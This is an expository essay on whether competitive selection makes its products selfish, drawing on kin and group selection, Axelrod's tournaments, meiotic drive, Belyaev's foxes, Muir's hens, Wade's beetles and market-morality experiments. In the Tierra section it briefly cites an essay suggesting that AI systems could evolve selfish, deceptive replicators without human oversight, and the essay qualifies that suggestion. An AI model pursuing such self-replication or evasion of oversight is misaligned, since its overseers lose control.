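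Some anthropologists think that this underrates how well people adjust to new circumstances. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder found that among the Kipsigis of Kenya, men with more land had more wives and more surviving children, as we would expect if they were pursuing fitness. But we would see the same pattern if they simply wanted land, status and wives. Human adaptations include the ability to plan, so people often pursue goals with great persistence. These goals are things like food, safety, respect and their children's welfare, which in the past tended to go with reproduction. Whether they include a concern for others depends on which behaviour helped people's ancestors reproduce and on which mechanism happened to produce that behaviour.

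### Firms that survive without seeking profit

Economists have had the same argument about firms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian asked readers to imagine thousands of motorists leaving Chicago by roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road will still be moving, and an onlooker might praise their drivers for foresight. An economist who knew where the petrol was could predict the traffic without knowing what the drivers were thinking. Alchian argued that markets work similarly. Firms that make a profit survive, whether through skill, imitation or luck, so an economist can predict what kinds of firm will be common without assuming that anyone calculates.

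In 1953, Milton Friedman compared firms to the leaves of a tree, which are arranged as if each leaf had worked out how to get the most sunlight. He argued that businesses behave as if they were trying to get the highest possible returns, because those that behave very differently do not last. The owner's decisions could actually come from habit or chance. Friedman's claim was stronger than Alchian's, which required only that a surviving firm make some profit.

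Sidney Winter argued in 1964 and in later work that the argument depends on something like heredity. If a baker sets a good price this year by chance, next year's price may be terrible, and a second shop bought with this year's profit will only spread her bad decisions. Selection can favour a way of doing business only if firms stick to it and the profitable ones grow. Winter also saw that markets reward what firms do in the conditions they meet. One baker may charge £3 for a loaf because she has studied her costs, and another because her mother did. They do equally well while costs stay the same. If the price of flour doubles, the first will raise her price and the second may go bankrupt, so an economist who had treated them as the same would mispredict how they respond to the change.

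In 2002, Lawrence Blume and David Easley put Friedman's claim into a mathematical model of a whole economy. When firms could grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, the market favoured those that maximised profit, as Friedman had said, but the economy did not always become efficient. When firms could also raise money from investors, his claim could fail.

Their earlier work, from 1992, shows that a market can even eliminate people who rationally pursue the highest expected return. For example, a coin toss might return three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. An investor who wants the highest expected wealth stakes everything each time, since each pound staked returns £1.50 on average. She has one chance in 1,024 of still having any money after ten tosses. A cautious investor stakes a quarter of his wealth each time, so heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails by 0.75. One head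 and one tail leave him with 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 times what he had, and over many tosses he almost certainly gets rich. The survivors in such a market will mostly be people who bet as he does, and he may have staked a quarter because he understood the odds, because he was nervous, or because his father always did.

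## How selection can favour costly help

In Mackie's story of birds and ticks, the cheats win because they get as much grooming as the suckers without grooming others. Evolutionary altruism, which lowers the helper's fitness and raises another's, always loses in this way if helpers and non-helpers receive the same amount of help, but it can spread if helpers receive more.

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson worked out how much more in their 1998 book *Unto Others*. Suppose that animals interact in pairs and that offspring take after their parents. Every animal has a base fitness *x*. An altruist pays a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*, and a selfish animal does nothing:

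| | Partner is an altruist | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist's fitness** | *x* − *c* + *b* | *x* − *c* |
| **Selfish animal's fitness** | *x* + *b* | *x* |

With either kind of partner, a selfish animal does better than an altruist by *c*. But the two types may not have the same partners equally often. Let *p* be the probability that an altruist's partner is an altruist, and *q* the probability that a selfish animal's partner is an altruist. The average fitnesses are then

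altruist: *x* − *c* + *pb*

selfish: *x* + *qb*

and altruists do better when

*p* − *q* > *c*/*b*

If animals pair up at random, *p* equals *q*, and altruists lose no matter how little they sacrifice or how much their help benefits others. If each type meets only its own kind, *p* − *q* is 1, and any help that benefits the recipient more than the helper sacrifices will spread.

### Hamilton's rule

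Family life is the commonest reason why helpers meet helpers. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative when

*r* > *c*/*b*

where *r* is the relatedness of the two animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines this as the probability that, at a given place in the genome, they have copies of one gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, so an act that costs 1 unit of fitness must bring a sibling more than 2 units, or a cousin more than 8.

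Hamilton's rule follows from the condition for pairs. Let *f* be the share of altruists in the whole population. With probability *r*, an animal's partner has the same ancestral gene and is therefore of the same type. Otherwise the partner is like a random member of the population. This gives

*p* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*f*

*q* = (1 − *r*)*f*

and so *p* − *q* = *r*.

The animals don't have to know who their relatives are. A bird that feeds whatever chick is in its nest will usually be feeding its own, although cuckoos exploit this. Hamilton realised in the 1970s that kinship isn't essential either. If a gene for helping also made animals prefer a certain feeding ground, helpers would meet there and benefit one another. In practice, when helpers benefit other helpers, it is still mainly because they are related.

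The same reasoning applies to harm. Gardner (2020) points out in *Price's equation made clear* that relatedness is negative when two animals are less genetically alike than random members of the population. Selection can then favour an animal that reduces its own reproductive success to hurt its neighbour. The fire ant workers that behead queens lacking the workers' gene variant are an extreme case, because their victims are certain not to carry it.

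The simple rule also assumes that costs and benefits add up, which they may not. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two selfish partners get 5 units each, two altruists get 11 each, and in a mixed pair the altruist gets 0 and the selfish animal 20. Helping a selfish partner therefore costs the altruist 5 units and gains the partner 15. If these amounts simply added up, two altruists would get 15 each, not 11, and helping would spread whenever *r* is above 5/15, or 1/3. With the actual payoffs and *r* = 1/2, altruists do better than selfish animals only while they make up less than a quarter of the population. At 10% of the population, altruists average 6.05 units against 5.75 for the selfish, but at 50% they average 8.25 against 8.75.

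Some biologists defend the rule by defining *b* and *c* as the slopes of the straight lines that best fit the data on fitness. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, objects that these slopes predict nothing new, because they are calculated from data that already include the change and so always agree with its direction. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, instead derives a family of rules. Hamilton's original covers effects that simply add together, and the others have extra terms for effects that don't.

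### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Helpers can also meet helpers because a population divides into groups with uneven shares of them. Sober and Wilson's main example has two groups of 100, one with 20 altruists and the other with 80. The base fitness is 10, and each altruist pays 1 to produce a benefit of 5, shared equally among the other 99 members of its group. An altruist in the first group therefore has, on average, 10 − 1 + 5 × 19/99 = 9.96 offspring. Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, sets out the figures for each group, from which the averages for the whole population follow:

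| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruists at the start** | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| **Offspring per altruist** | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| **Offspring per selfish animal** | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| **Total offspring** | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| **Altruists among the offspring** | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

The share of altruists falls in both groups but rises overall, because the group with more altruists produces more of the next generation. The condition for pairs gives the same answer. On average, 67.7% of an altruist's companions are altruists, compared with 32.3% of a selfish animal's. The difference is 0.35, which is more than *c*/*b* = 0.2.

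The gain depends on the groups regularly mixing and then dividing unevenly again. If these two groups stayed apart and kept growing, the share of altruists in the whole population would reach about 59% after eight generations. After that it would fall towards zero, because nearly all the animals would by then belong to the second group, where the share of altruists was steadily shrinking.

An equation published by George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, shows how much each effect contributes. In the form that van Veelen uses, it says

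mean fitness × change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) + E(fitness × change from parent to offspring)

"Cov" stands for covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter, and "E" for an average. Here the trait is 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish animal. Offspring inherit their parents' trait, so the last term is zero. The covariance splits into a part between groups and a part within them.

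Between groups, the shares of altruists lie 0.3 either side of the overall 0.5, and the mean fitnesses, 10.8 and 13.2, lie 1.2 either side of 12. Within each group, the covariance is the share of altruists times the share of selfish animals times the difference in their fitness:

between groups: 0.3 × 1.2 = +0.36

within groups: 0.2 × 0.8 × (−1.05) = −0.168

total: 0.192

Dividing by the mean fitness of 12 gives 0.016, which is the rise from 50% to 51.6%. Gardner stresses that the equation is true by definition. It gives a precise meaning to "selection" in any population, but it can't predict what a population will do.

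### The averaging fallacy and the case for kin selection

Across both groups, altruists average 12.38 offspring and selfish animals 11.62, so altruists will increase. But any altruist in either group would have had one more offspring if it had stopped helping. Sober and Wilson use the term "averaging fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from the higher average that helping is in the helper's interest and therefore selfish. A trait that selection favours always has the higher average, so this reasoning would make every such trait selfish by definition.

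Many biologists accept that the helpers are altruists but see no need for group selection. In 2007 Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner argued that kin selection explains the same facts. Helping lowers the helper's fitness, but the gene for helping spreads because those who receive the help tend to carry it. They said that no known case requires group selection, and that models based on relatedness are usually easier to build and test. Gardner later wrote that the quarrel had been "largely over nothing", because the two sides divide the same covariance in different ways.

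Gildenhuys also complains that Sober and Wilson's calculation never uses a value for group fitness. This is a weak objection, because one can define a group's fitness as the average of its members', as Gardner does. A more serious problem is that the between-group term can be positive even when individuals don't affect each other. Suppose the trait in the two groups is better digestion instead of helping, and it gives its owner one extra offspring. The groups' mean fitnesses are then 10.2 and 10.8, and the between-group term is 0.3 × 0.3 = +0.09, although living in a group makes no difference to any animal's fitness. So one can't use the equation to identify group selection without a causal account of why the groups differ.

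Researchers still disagree about whether the two approaches are equivalent. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of these models, 68 of which discussed the question. Of those, 3 rejected equivalence outright, 12 accepted it without qualification, and 53 argued that it depended on the case or that models with equivalent mathematics could still explain different things.

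Under both accounts, selection can produce behaviour that is not selfish, because competition can spread behaviour that leaves an animal with fewer offspring than it would otherwise have had.

The choice matters more for help that also benefits the helper. Suppose an act gives the actor 10 units and its partner 20. It spreads even if animals pair up at random, since the actor gains no matter what its partner does. Wilson calls it weakly altruistic because the actor ends up behind a partner who doesn't return the help. West and his colleagues call it mutual benefit, which seems a better name because an animal that stopped helping would be worse off.

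### Help that comes back

Help can also spread when the recipient returns it. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that animals could evolve to help non-relatives if the two met repeatedly and could recognise and refuse partners who had not helped them. Clear examples in animals other than humans are rare, but vampire bats may be one. A bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not, and is more likely to do so for a bat that recently shared with it. The helper loses out in the short term, but its help isn't evolutionary altruism if it gains over its lifetime.

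The standard model of reciprocity is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting scores higher in any single round, but it can provoke the other player to defect in later rounds.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for this game and had every program play every other. The first tournament had 14 entries and a program that chose at random. Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. As Axelrod (1980) reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the 62 entrants to the second tournament knew the results of the first, but Tit for Tat won again.

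Axelrod's final code for the second tournament is lost, but the submitted programs survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran it 25,000 times. The table gives the authors of the five best programs in each case, with the first tournament's order from Axelrod-Python's *Tournaments*, a page about a software library for such contests:

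| Place | First tournament | Second tournament | Second tournament, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rapoport (Tit for Tat) | Rapoport (Tit for Tat) | Rapoport (Tit for Tat) |
| 2 | Tideman and Chieruzzi | Champion | Borufsen |
| 3 | Nydegger | Borufsen | Adams |
| 4 | Grofman | Cave | Cave |
| 5 | Shubik | Adams | Harrington |

Tit for Tat won 63% of the reruns and Otto Borufsen's program 31%, so its original victory was likely but also somewhat lucky.

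Tit for Tat can never score more than its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won overall because it drew or narrowly lost matches in which both sides scored well, while more aggressive programs beat their opponents in low-scoring matches. The altruists in the two groups also did worse than the animals around them but better than the population average.

### When nice strategies win

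Axelrod called a strategy "nice" if it is never the first to defect. How well nice strategies do depends partly on how long the players expect to go on meeting. Let *w* be the probability that another round follows the present one. Against Tit for Tat, the average totals are

always cooperate, or play Tit for Tat: 3/(1 − *w*)

always defect: 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

defect in every other round: 5/(1 − *w*²)

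Cooperating beats constant defection when *w* is above 1/2, and beats alternation when *w* is above 2/3, which means matches average more than three rounds.

Nice strategies also need one another's company. If *w* is 0.9, two Tit for Tat players average 30 points each, two constant defectors average 10, and a Tit for Tat player averages 9 against a defector. A single Tit for Tat player in a population of defectors therefore does worse than they do. But a few of them will do better if just over one in 21 of their matches is with their own kind, since

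9 + 21 × (1/21) = 10

Repetition greatly reduces the amount of sorting that helpers need, but some is still necessary for them to get started.

Mistakes are another danger. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another accident can restore cooperation or make both defect every time, and over a very long match with rare mistakes the average is only 2.25. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, Borufsen's program came tenth among the original entries and Tit for Tat finished below it. A more forgiving player can avoid the problem, such as Generous Tit for Tat, which cooperates after about a third of its opponent's defections.

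The other entrants had helped Tit for Tat too. Many had designed their programs to do well with strategies like it, and on average the programs cooperated 75% of the time. Knight and colleagues found that in a field of 272 strategies, most of the top places went to programs trained by computer algorithms. These cooperated with one another but exploited weaker opponents. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports similar results for 195 strategies. The winners were nice and reciprocated, but were also clever, adaptable and slightly envious, which contradicts Axelrod's advice not to try to outdo one's partner.

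### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player can guarantee itself a larger share of the gains than its opponent. By choosing suitable probabilities of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round, it can force the long-run scores to satisfy, for example,

own score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1)

However the opponent plays, the extortioner's average gain over the 1 point a round from mutual defection is three times the opponent's. The opponent scores most by always cooperating, which earns it an average of 1.91 points a round and the extortioner 3.73.

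Extortion works only on opponents who give in. When two such extortioners meet, each one's score must exceed 1 by three times as much as the other's, which is possible only if both score exactly 1. Tit for Tat ends up level with any opponent in a long match, so an extortioner averages 1 point against it too.

The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin studied a generous counterpart, which might enforce

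3 − own score = 2 × (3 − opponent's score)

Here the player falls short of the 3 points for mutual cooperation by twice as much as its opponent does. It never does better than its opponent, but two such players get 3 points each. When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, a generous strategy of this kind came first with an average score of 2.83, and Tit for Tat came fourth.

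Stewart and Plotkin showed in 2013 that generous strategies also tend to replace extortionate ones when successful strategies spread through a large population. Extortion can do well in very small populations. If there are only two players and the one with more points takes over, a strategy that never outscores its opponent cannot win. Nice strategies can succeed only when selection depends on total score rather than on beating each opponent.

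### Genes that cheat in meiosis

Competition among genes can also favour a gene that harms the animal carrying it. Animals have two copies of most genes, and meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an equal chance of being passed on. Genes called meiotic drivers are passed on more than half the time. In house mice, a stretch of chromosome called the *t* haplotype makes proteins that stop sperm from swimming properly, and protects the sperm that carry it. A male with one copy often passes it to 90% or more of his young. But males with two copies are sterile, and many versions of the haplotype kill embryos that have two copies.

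Suppose that a male mouse would father 100 young if meiosis were fair, and only 80 with a driver that is passed to 90% of them. The driver is then in 72 of his young instead of 50. It would still gain if he fathered only 56. The driver is selfish in Dawkins's sense, but the mouse gets nothing from it and has fewer descendants as a result.

Most of his other genes lose too. A gene on a different chromosome is passed to half his young whether or not the driver is active, so his reduced fertility means it reaches 40 young instead of 50. Selection will therefore favour a mutation there that disables the driver and restores his fertility. Genes very close to the driver are an exception, because they are usually passed on with it. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament, in which the many genes that lose from a gene like the driver outnumber the few that gain.

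There is good evidence that genomes suppress drivers. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, some X chromosomes disable sperm that carry a Y, so males have mostly daughters. Flies in many places carry such an X and still have equal numbers of sons and daughters, because genes elsewhere in the genome silence it. The bias appeared when biologists crossed these flies with flies from places where the suppressors were missing.

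Suppression isn't guaranteed, because a suitable mutation has to arise before selection can favour it. The *t* haplotype has survived in wild mice for more than a million years.

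## Experiments on breeding, digital evolution and markets

Breeding can be as harsh as natural selection, since a breeder keeps a few animals and kills or sells the rest in each generation. But the breeder also decides which traits to select for, and whether to select animals individually or in groups. In experiments on foxes, hens and beetles, these decisions greatly affected the animals' temperament, which suggests that harsh selection alone does not make animals harsh.

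### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes at an institute in Novosibirsk, Siberia. He thought the first people to domesticate animals had mainly needed ones that tolerated humans, and that other common features of domestic animals, such as patchy coats and floppy ears, came along with tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who joined him early on and took over after his death, describes the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

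Belyaev started with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it. The foxes got a final score at seven or eight months. The lowest class fled or bit, the middle class put up with handling, and the top class wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, the team had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs.

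Only the tamest foxes bred. Trut puts the share in later years at 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females, while Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, gives a round figure of 10% for both sexes together. The staff did not train the foxes, so that any lasting change would come from their genes. The share of elite foxes rose steadily. The figure for the sixth generation comes from Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, and the others are Trut's:

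| Generation | Elite foxes |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 | 70–80% |

The breeding process was not friendly. Most of the foxes spent their lives in cages, with only brief human contact. About seven in eight never bred, and for years the institute covered most of its costs by selling the pelts of the foxes it culled.

A standard formula in animal breeding shows why the change could be so fast:

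change per generation = heritability × (parents' average − population average)

Heritability is the share of the variation among animals that is due to inherited differences. Belyaev's team estimated it at about 35% for the foxes' defensive reactions to people, based on early tests that included moving embryos between tame and aggressive mothers. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5% of males and the top 20% of females together average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. The next generation should be tamer by 0.35 × 1.7, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Ten generations at that rate would move the average fox beyond almost any animal in the founding population. The real rate surely varied, but the calculation shows that selection could have produced a change this large by concentrating gene variants the founders already carried. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing Detects Genetic Structure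 and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a study of the foxes' DNA, draws the same conclusion from the speed of the response.

The institute also bred a second line of foxes for aggression, which Dugatkin describes as a comparison for studies of gene activity in the brain. The two lines developed opposite temperaments because the breeders selected for opposite behaviour, so cages and strict culling alone can't have determined temperament.

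The tame foxes could still be aggressive towards each other, however. When Trut's team tested pups in groups, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention. The breeders had scored foxes only on how they treated people.

The scores also don't show why a fox licks a hand. Part of the change was that the foxes became less fearful. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting levels of stress hormones were slightly more than half those of a control group, and by the thirtieth generation they had halved again. Tame pups begin to show fear at nine weeks or later, compared with six weeks for ordinary pups. Trut describes foxes raised as pets as devoted, and they may well be, but a fox that was merely unafraid and liked attention could have earned the same score.

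### Where the foxes came from

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred them since the 1880s. Mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to young, linked all 24 of the experimental foxes tested to Canada. The experiment therefore didn't turn wild animals into pets in ten generations, as people often say. The farm foxes were unusually friendly long before Belyaev. A photograph from 1922 shows Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur trade, holding one in his arms, and in 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to Russia.

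This corrects Dugatkin, who writes that the experiment started with what amounted to wild foxes. It corrects Trut less, because she had said in 1999 that the founders were already tamer than their wild relatives. Lord and colleagues mainly challenge the "domestication syndrome", the set of physical traits that Belyaev expected to come with tameness. Coats with white patches had already appeared on the Canadian farms. They became more common in the tame line, at 12% compared with 1% in unselected foxes, but a difference like that could be due to chance in such a small breeding population. Lord and colleagues also found no data on whether the tamest individuals were the ones with patches. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) reports that the aggressive foxes have some of these traits too, which is a problem for Belyaev's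 theory. Living and breeding in cages may have favoured the traits whatever the foxes' temperament.

Trut disputes the argument. According to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, she accepts only that a small share of the farm foxes, under 10%, were not very fearful or aggressive. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, grant some of the points about the foxes' origins but think the test for a domestication trait was too strict. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, reply that tameness is the only trait all domesticated animals share, and that they share it because it is part of what people mean by "domesticated".

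The objection seriously weakens the claims about ears and coats. It weakens the claim about temperament much less, since nobody in this dispute denies that the selected foxes became tamer than unselected ones. It does mean that Belyaev started with a population in which some animals were fairly calm and made extreme calm common. The same amount of selection on truly wild animals might have achieved far less. When he tried river otters from the wild, few bred in captivity, and he gave up.

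### Hens chosen by the cage

Laying hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death. Breeders usually choose the individual birds that lay or survive best, which can make matters worse, because a hen may do well at her neighbours' expense. Suppose that a bully in a nine-bird cage lives 20 days longer than average and costs each of the other eight hens 5 days:

effect on herself + effect on the others = 20 − (8 × 5) = −20 days

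A breeder who ranks hens individually will keep those that bully their cagemates, and the bullies' daughters will bully too. Ranking whole cages instead will probably remove these hens from the flock.

In 1982 the poultry geneticist William Muir began breeding hens by ranking whole cages. He housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a group. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone and so could not be pecked. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

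The number of eggs per hen rose from 91 a year to 237, mainly because the hens lived longer. Average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348, which roughly doubled the yield. The surviving hens also laid more often, on 68% of days instead of 52%, which added about another 30%.

Muir kept his unselected hens in one-bird cages, so his figures don't show how they would have fared in group cages. Some of the fall in deaths could have come from better conditions, since cannibalism varies a lot with light, climate and crowding. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper also titled *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, made part of the missing comparison. After seven generations, they put selected hens, unselected hens and a commercial strain into 12-bird cages, all with beaks intact. The selected hens fought less than the unselected ones, and the commercial hens fought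 most.

When Craig and Muir set birds against each other in pairs, selected and unselected hens behaved alike, but selected males were more aggressive than unselected males and tended to dominate them. There was only one selected line, so the result for males could be due to chance in which families survived. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the breed had become peaceful by nature. Muir had selected families whose hens lived and laid well together in a cage, and how a cock treated a strange cock did not affect which families he chose.

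The hen experiment also lacked a line bred from the best individual birds under the same conditions. Muir later made that comparison in Japanese quail, which he kept in groups of 16 and selected for body weight. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results. In one line, Muir chose parents by their estimated genetic effect on their own weight, and in the other he added their effect on their companions' weight. After six generations, the second line was heavier and had slightly fewer deaths. In the first, deaths rose and the birds were, if anything, lighter, even though they had been selected for their own weight.

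Choosing groups isn't the only remedy. Ellen and colleagues calculated how one generation of selection would change the survival of crossbred hens, in days, under a standard strength of selection:

| | Unrelated cage mates | Half sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing single hens** | −8.1 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
| **Choosing whole cages** | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |

A hen that kills her sisters also removes many copies of her own genes, so selecting single birds works tolerably well when the hens in a cage are sisters. The breeder can therefore discourage killing by changing either what she selects or which hens share a cage. Selecting single birds does not always backfire. In the purebred hens Ellen and colleagues studied, those with good genes for their own survival were not, on the whole, worse for their neighbours, and the same calculation gives a gain of 9.7 days even when cage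 mates are unrelated.

Results outside the laboratory are less consistent. When Ellen and her colleagues bred hens for survival within a commercial company's normal operations, the selected hens outlived unselected ones by 13 days in one generation and 19 in another, but died 12 days sooner in a third.

### Beetles selected for large and small colonies

The biologist Michael Wade's work on flour beetles shows that selecting groups, as was done with the hens, need not make animals kinder. For *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), Wade let small colonies breed and counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment he founded new colonies from those with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, the colonies selected for high numbers averaged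 178 beetles and those selected for low numbers averaged 20.

Flour beetles eat one another's eggs and pupae. This feeds the cannibal and removes competitors of its young, so selection within a colony can favour cannibalism even when it shrinks the colony. Selecting large colonies works against this, while selecting small ones reinforces it. When Wade later compared his lines, they differed in cannibalism, fertility and speed of development, and cannibalism helped keep the small colonies small. Such differences can be inherited. In *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001) studied strains of a related flour beetle that had kept their differences in cannibalism for over twenty years without further selection. They describe the effects of cannibalism on population size as dramatic.

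Wade selected among groups in both treatments and changed only the selection criterion. His small colonies were small partly because adults ate the young. Biologists who believed in group selection in the 1960s had instead expected it to produce animals that limited their breeding to avoid exhausting their food.

The usual criticism of such experiments is that they create conditions that are rare in nature. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, written by a supporter, cites a review by Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, which found that group selection had worked in every laboratory experiment. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions group selection needs to work well: small groups of close relatives, little movement between groups, and no breeding elsewhere by survivors of failed groups.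 Many biologists think this combination is too rare to matter much in the wild, and success in every laboratory experiment doesn't answer that objection. The carry-over inference, though, only requires that selection of groups can raise or lower cannibalism, and the beetle experiments are good evidence that it can.

### Programs that copied themselves

In each of these experiments, a person decided which animals would breed. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a computer world in which short programs copied themselves into a shared memory without anyone choosing among them. He wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long. Copying errors and random changes made later programs vary. When the memory filled up, a routine called the "reaper" deleted programs, starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors. Ray did not score the programs. Those that were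 copied fastest and avoided deletion longest became common.

Parasites soon appeared. One was only 45 instructions long because it had lost the part that does the copying, and it ran a neighbour's copying code instead. It was little more than half the length of the original program, so it could multiply faster while there were enough hosts. Then hosts evolved that the parasites could not use. After them came "hyper-parasites", which took over the processing time of any parasite that tried to exploit them and used it to copy themselves. Later, programs evolved that could reproduce only with the help of similar neighbours, followed by cheats that took advantage of them. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on whether AI systems could evolve, Boudry cites Tierra as a case of blind selection that produced selfish replicators, deception and arms races without human oversight.

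Boudry is right that nobody bred the parasites on purpose, but Ray's rules made them possible. A program in Tierra could not overwrite its neighbours, but it could read and run their code. If Ray had stopped programs from using each other's code, the 45-instruction parasite could not have copied itself. Tierra also started from a program that could already reproduce, and Ray could have chosen many other designs. So Tierra shows that exploitation can arise without anyone intending it, but does not show that exploitation always will.

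Deleting a program in Tierra hurts nobody, while the fox farm killed thousands of animals that could suffer. If the cruelty of a process carried over to its products, the foxes should have been nastier than Tierra's parasites, but they became tame. The parasites were "selfish" only in Dawkins's sense.

### Fairness and the market

People also call markets ruthless. Markets do select firms, as economists have long argued, but they mostly don't select people. Someone who makes a bad bargain for a goat is poorer afterwards but can bargain differently next week. If markets make people hard or fair, they do so mainly through what people learn and get used to, or through the choices they face at the time. An inference that a market's traits carry over to people therefore needs a different mechanism from one about foxes.

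Joseph Henrich and colleagues looked for the long-term effects of markets in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). They ran three games in 15 societies, ranging from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to people in rural Missouri. In the simplest, the dictator game, one player divides about a day's local wage with an anonymous member of the same community, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. In the third, an onlooker can pay to punish a low offer. The researchers measured each community's involvement in markets by the share of its calories that households bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered.

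People made more equal offers if their community bought more of its food or if they belonged to a world religion (Christianity or Islam in these societies). According to the fitted model, a member of a world religion in a community that bought all its food would offer more than a non-member in a community that bought none, by about 23 percentage points in the dictator game, 20 in the ultimatum game and 11 in the third. The dictator game is the most informative of the three because selfish players risk nothing in it.

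This counts against the idea that a selfish process must make people selfish, but it doesn't show that markets made anyone fair. Communities where people already trusted strangers may have found it easier to trade. It is also unclear what the games measured. The Hadza made some of the lowest offers, yet they share meat widely in their camps. People who use money every day may have a rule for dealing with someone they can't identify, and an anonymous cash game brings it to mind. Following such a rule benefits the stranger, but it isn't the same as generosity.

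### Ten euros or a mouse

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested the immediate effect of trading. Students in Bonn could either receive €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or receive nothing and have it live. The killing was real, but the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved some of them.

When students decided alone, 46% took the money. Others entered a market where a seller with a mouse in her care bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. In this market, 72% of sellers were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. With nine sellers and seven buyers in one market, the share was 76%. Falk and Szech had to offer people deciding alone nearly €50 to get about 72% of them to accept.

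The share had already risen by 26 percentage points in the market with one seller and one buyer, where the seller could save the mouse by refusing to trade. Most of the effect therefore can't come from sellers reasoning that somebody else will sell if they don't, though that excuse might matter in the larger market. Sellers could instead split the blame with a buyer, for example, or take a buyer's offer as a sign that the deal was acceptable.

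In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir proposed that repetition could explain Falk and Szech's result. The traders had made their decisions over several rounds, while the people who decided alone did so only once. Bartling and his colleagues found the same gap when they replicated this comparison, but people who decided alone many times also became less moral, without any market. This suggests that repetition caused most of the effect that Falk and Szech had attributed to trade. The objection is strong because it shows that a second difference between the groups matters. Real markets do involve repeated decisions, though families and offices do too.

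Also in 2023, Christoph Huber and colleagues asked independent research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 people. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, but the size of the effect varied so much between designs that any single experiment, including one with mice, is a poor guide to the overall effect.

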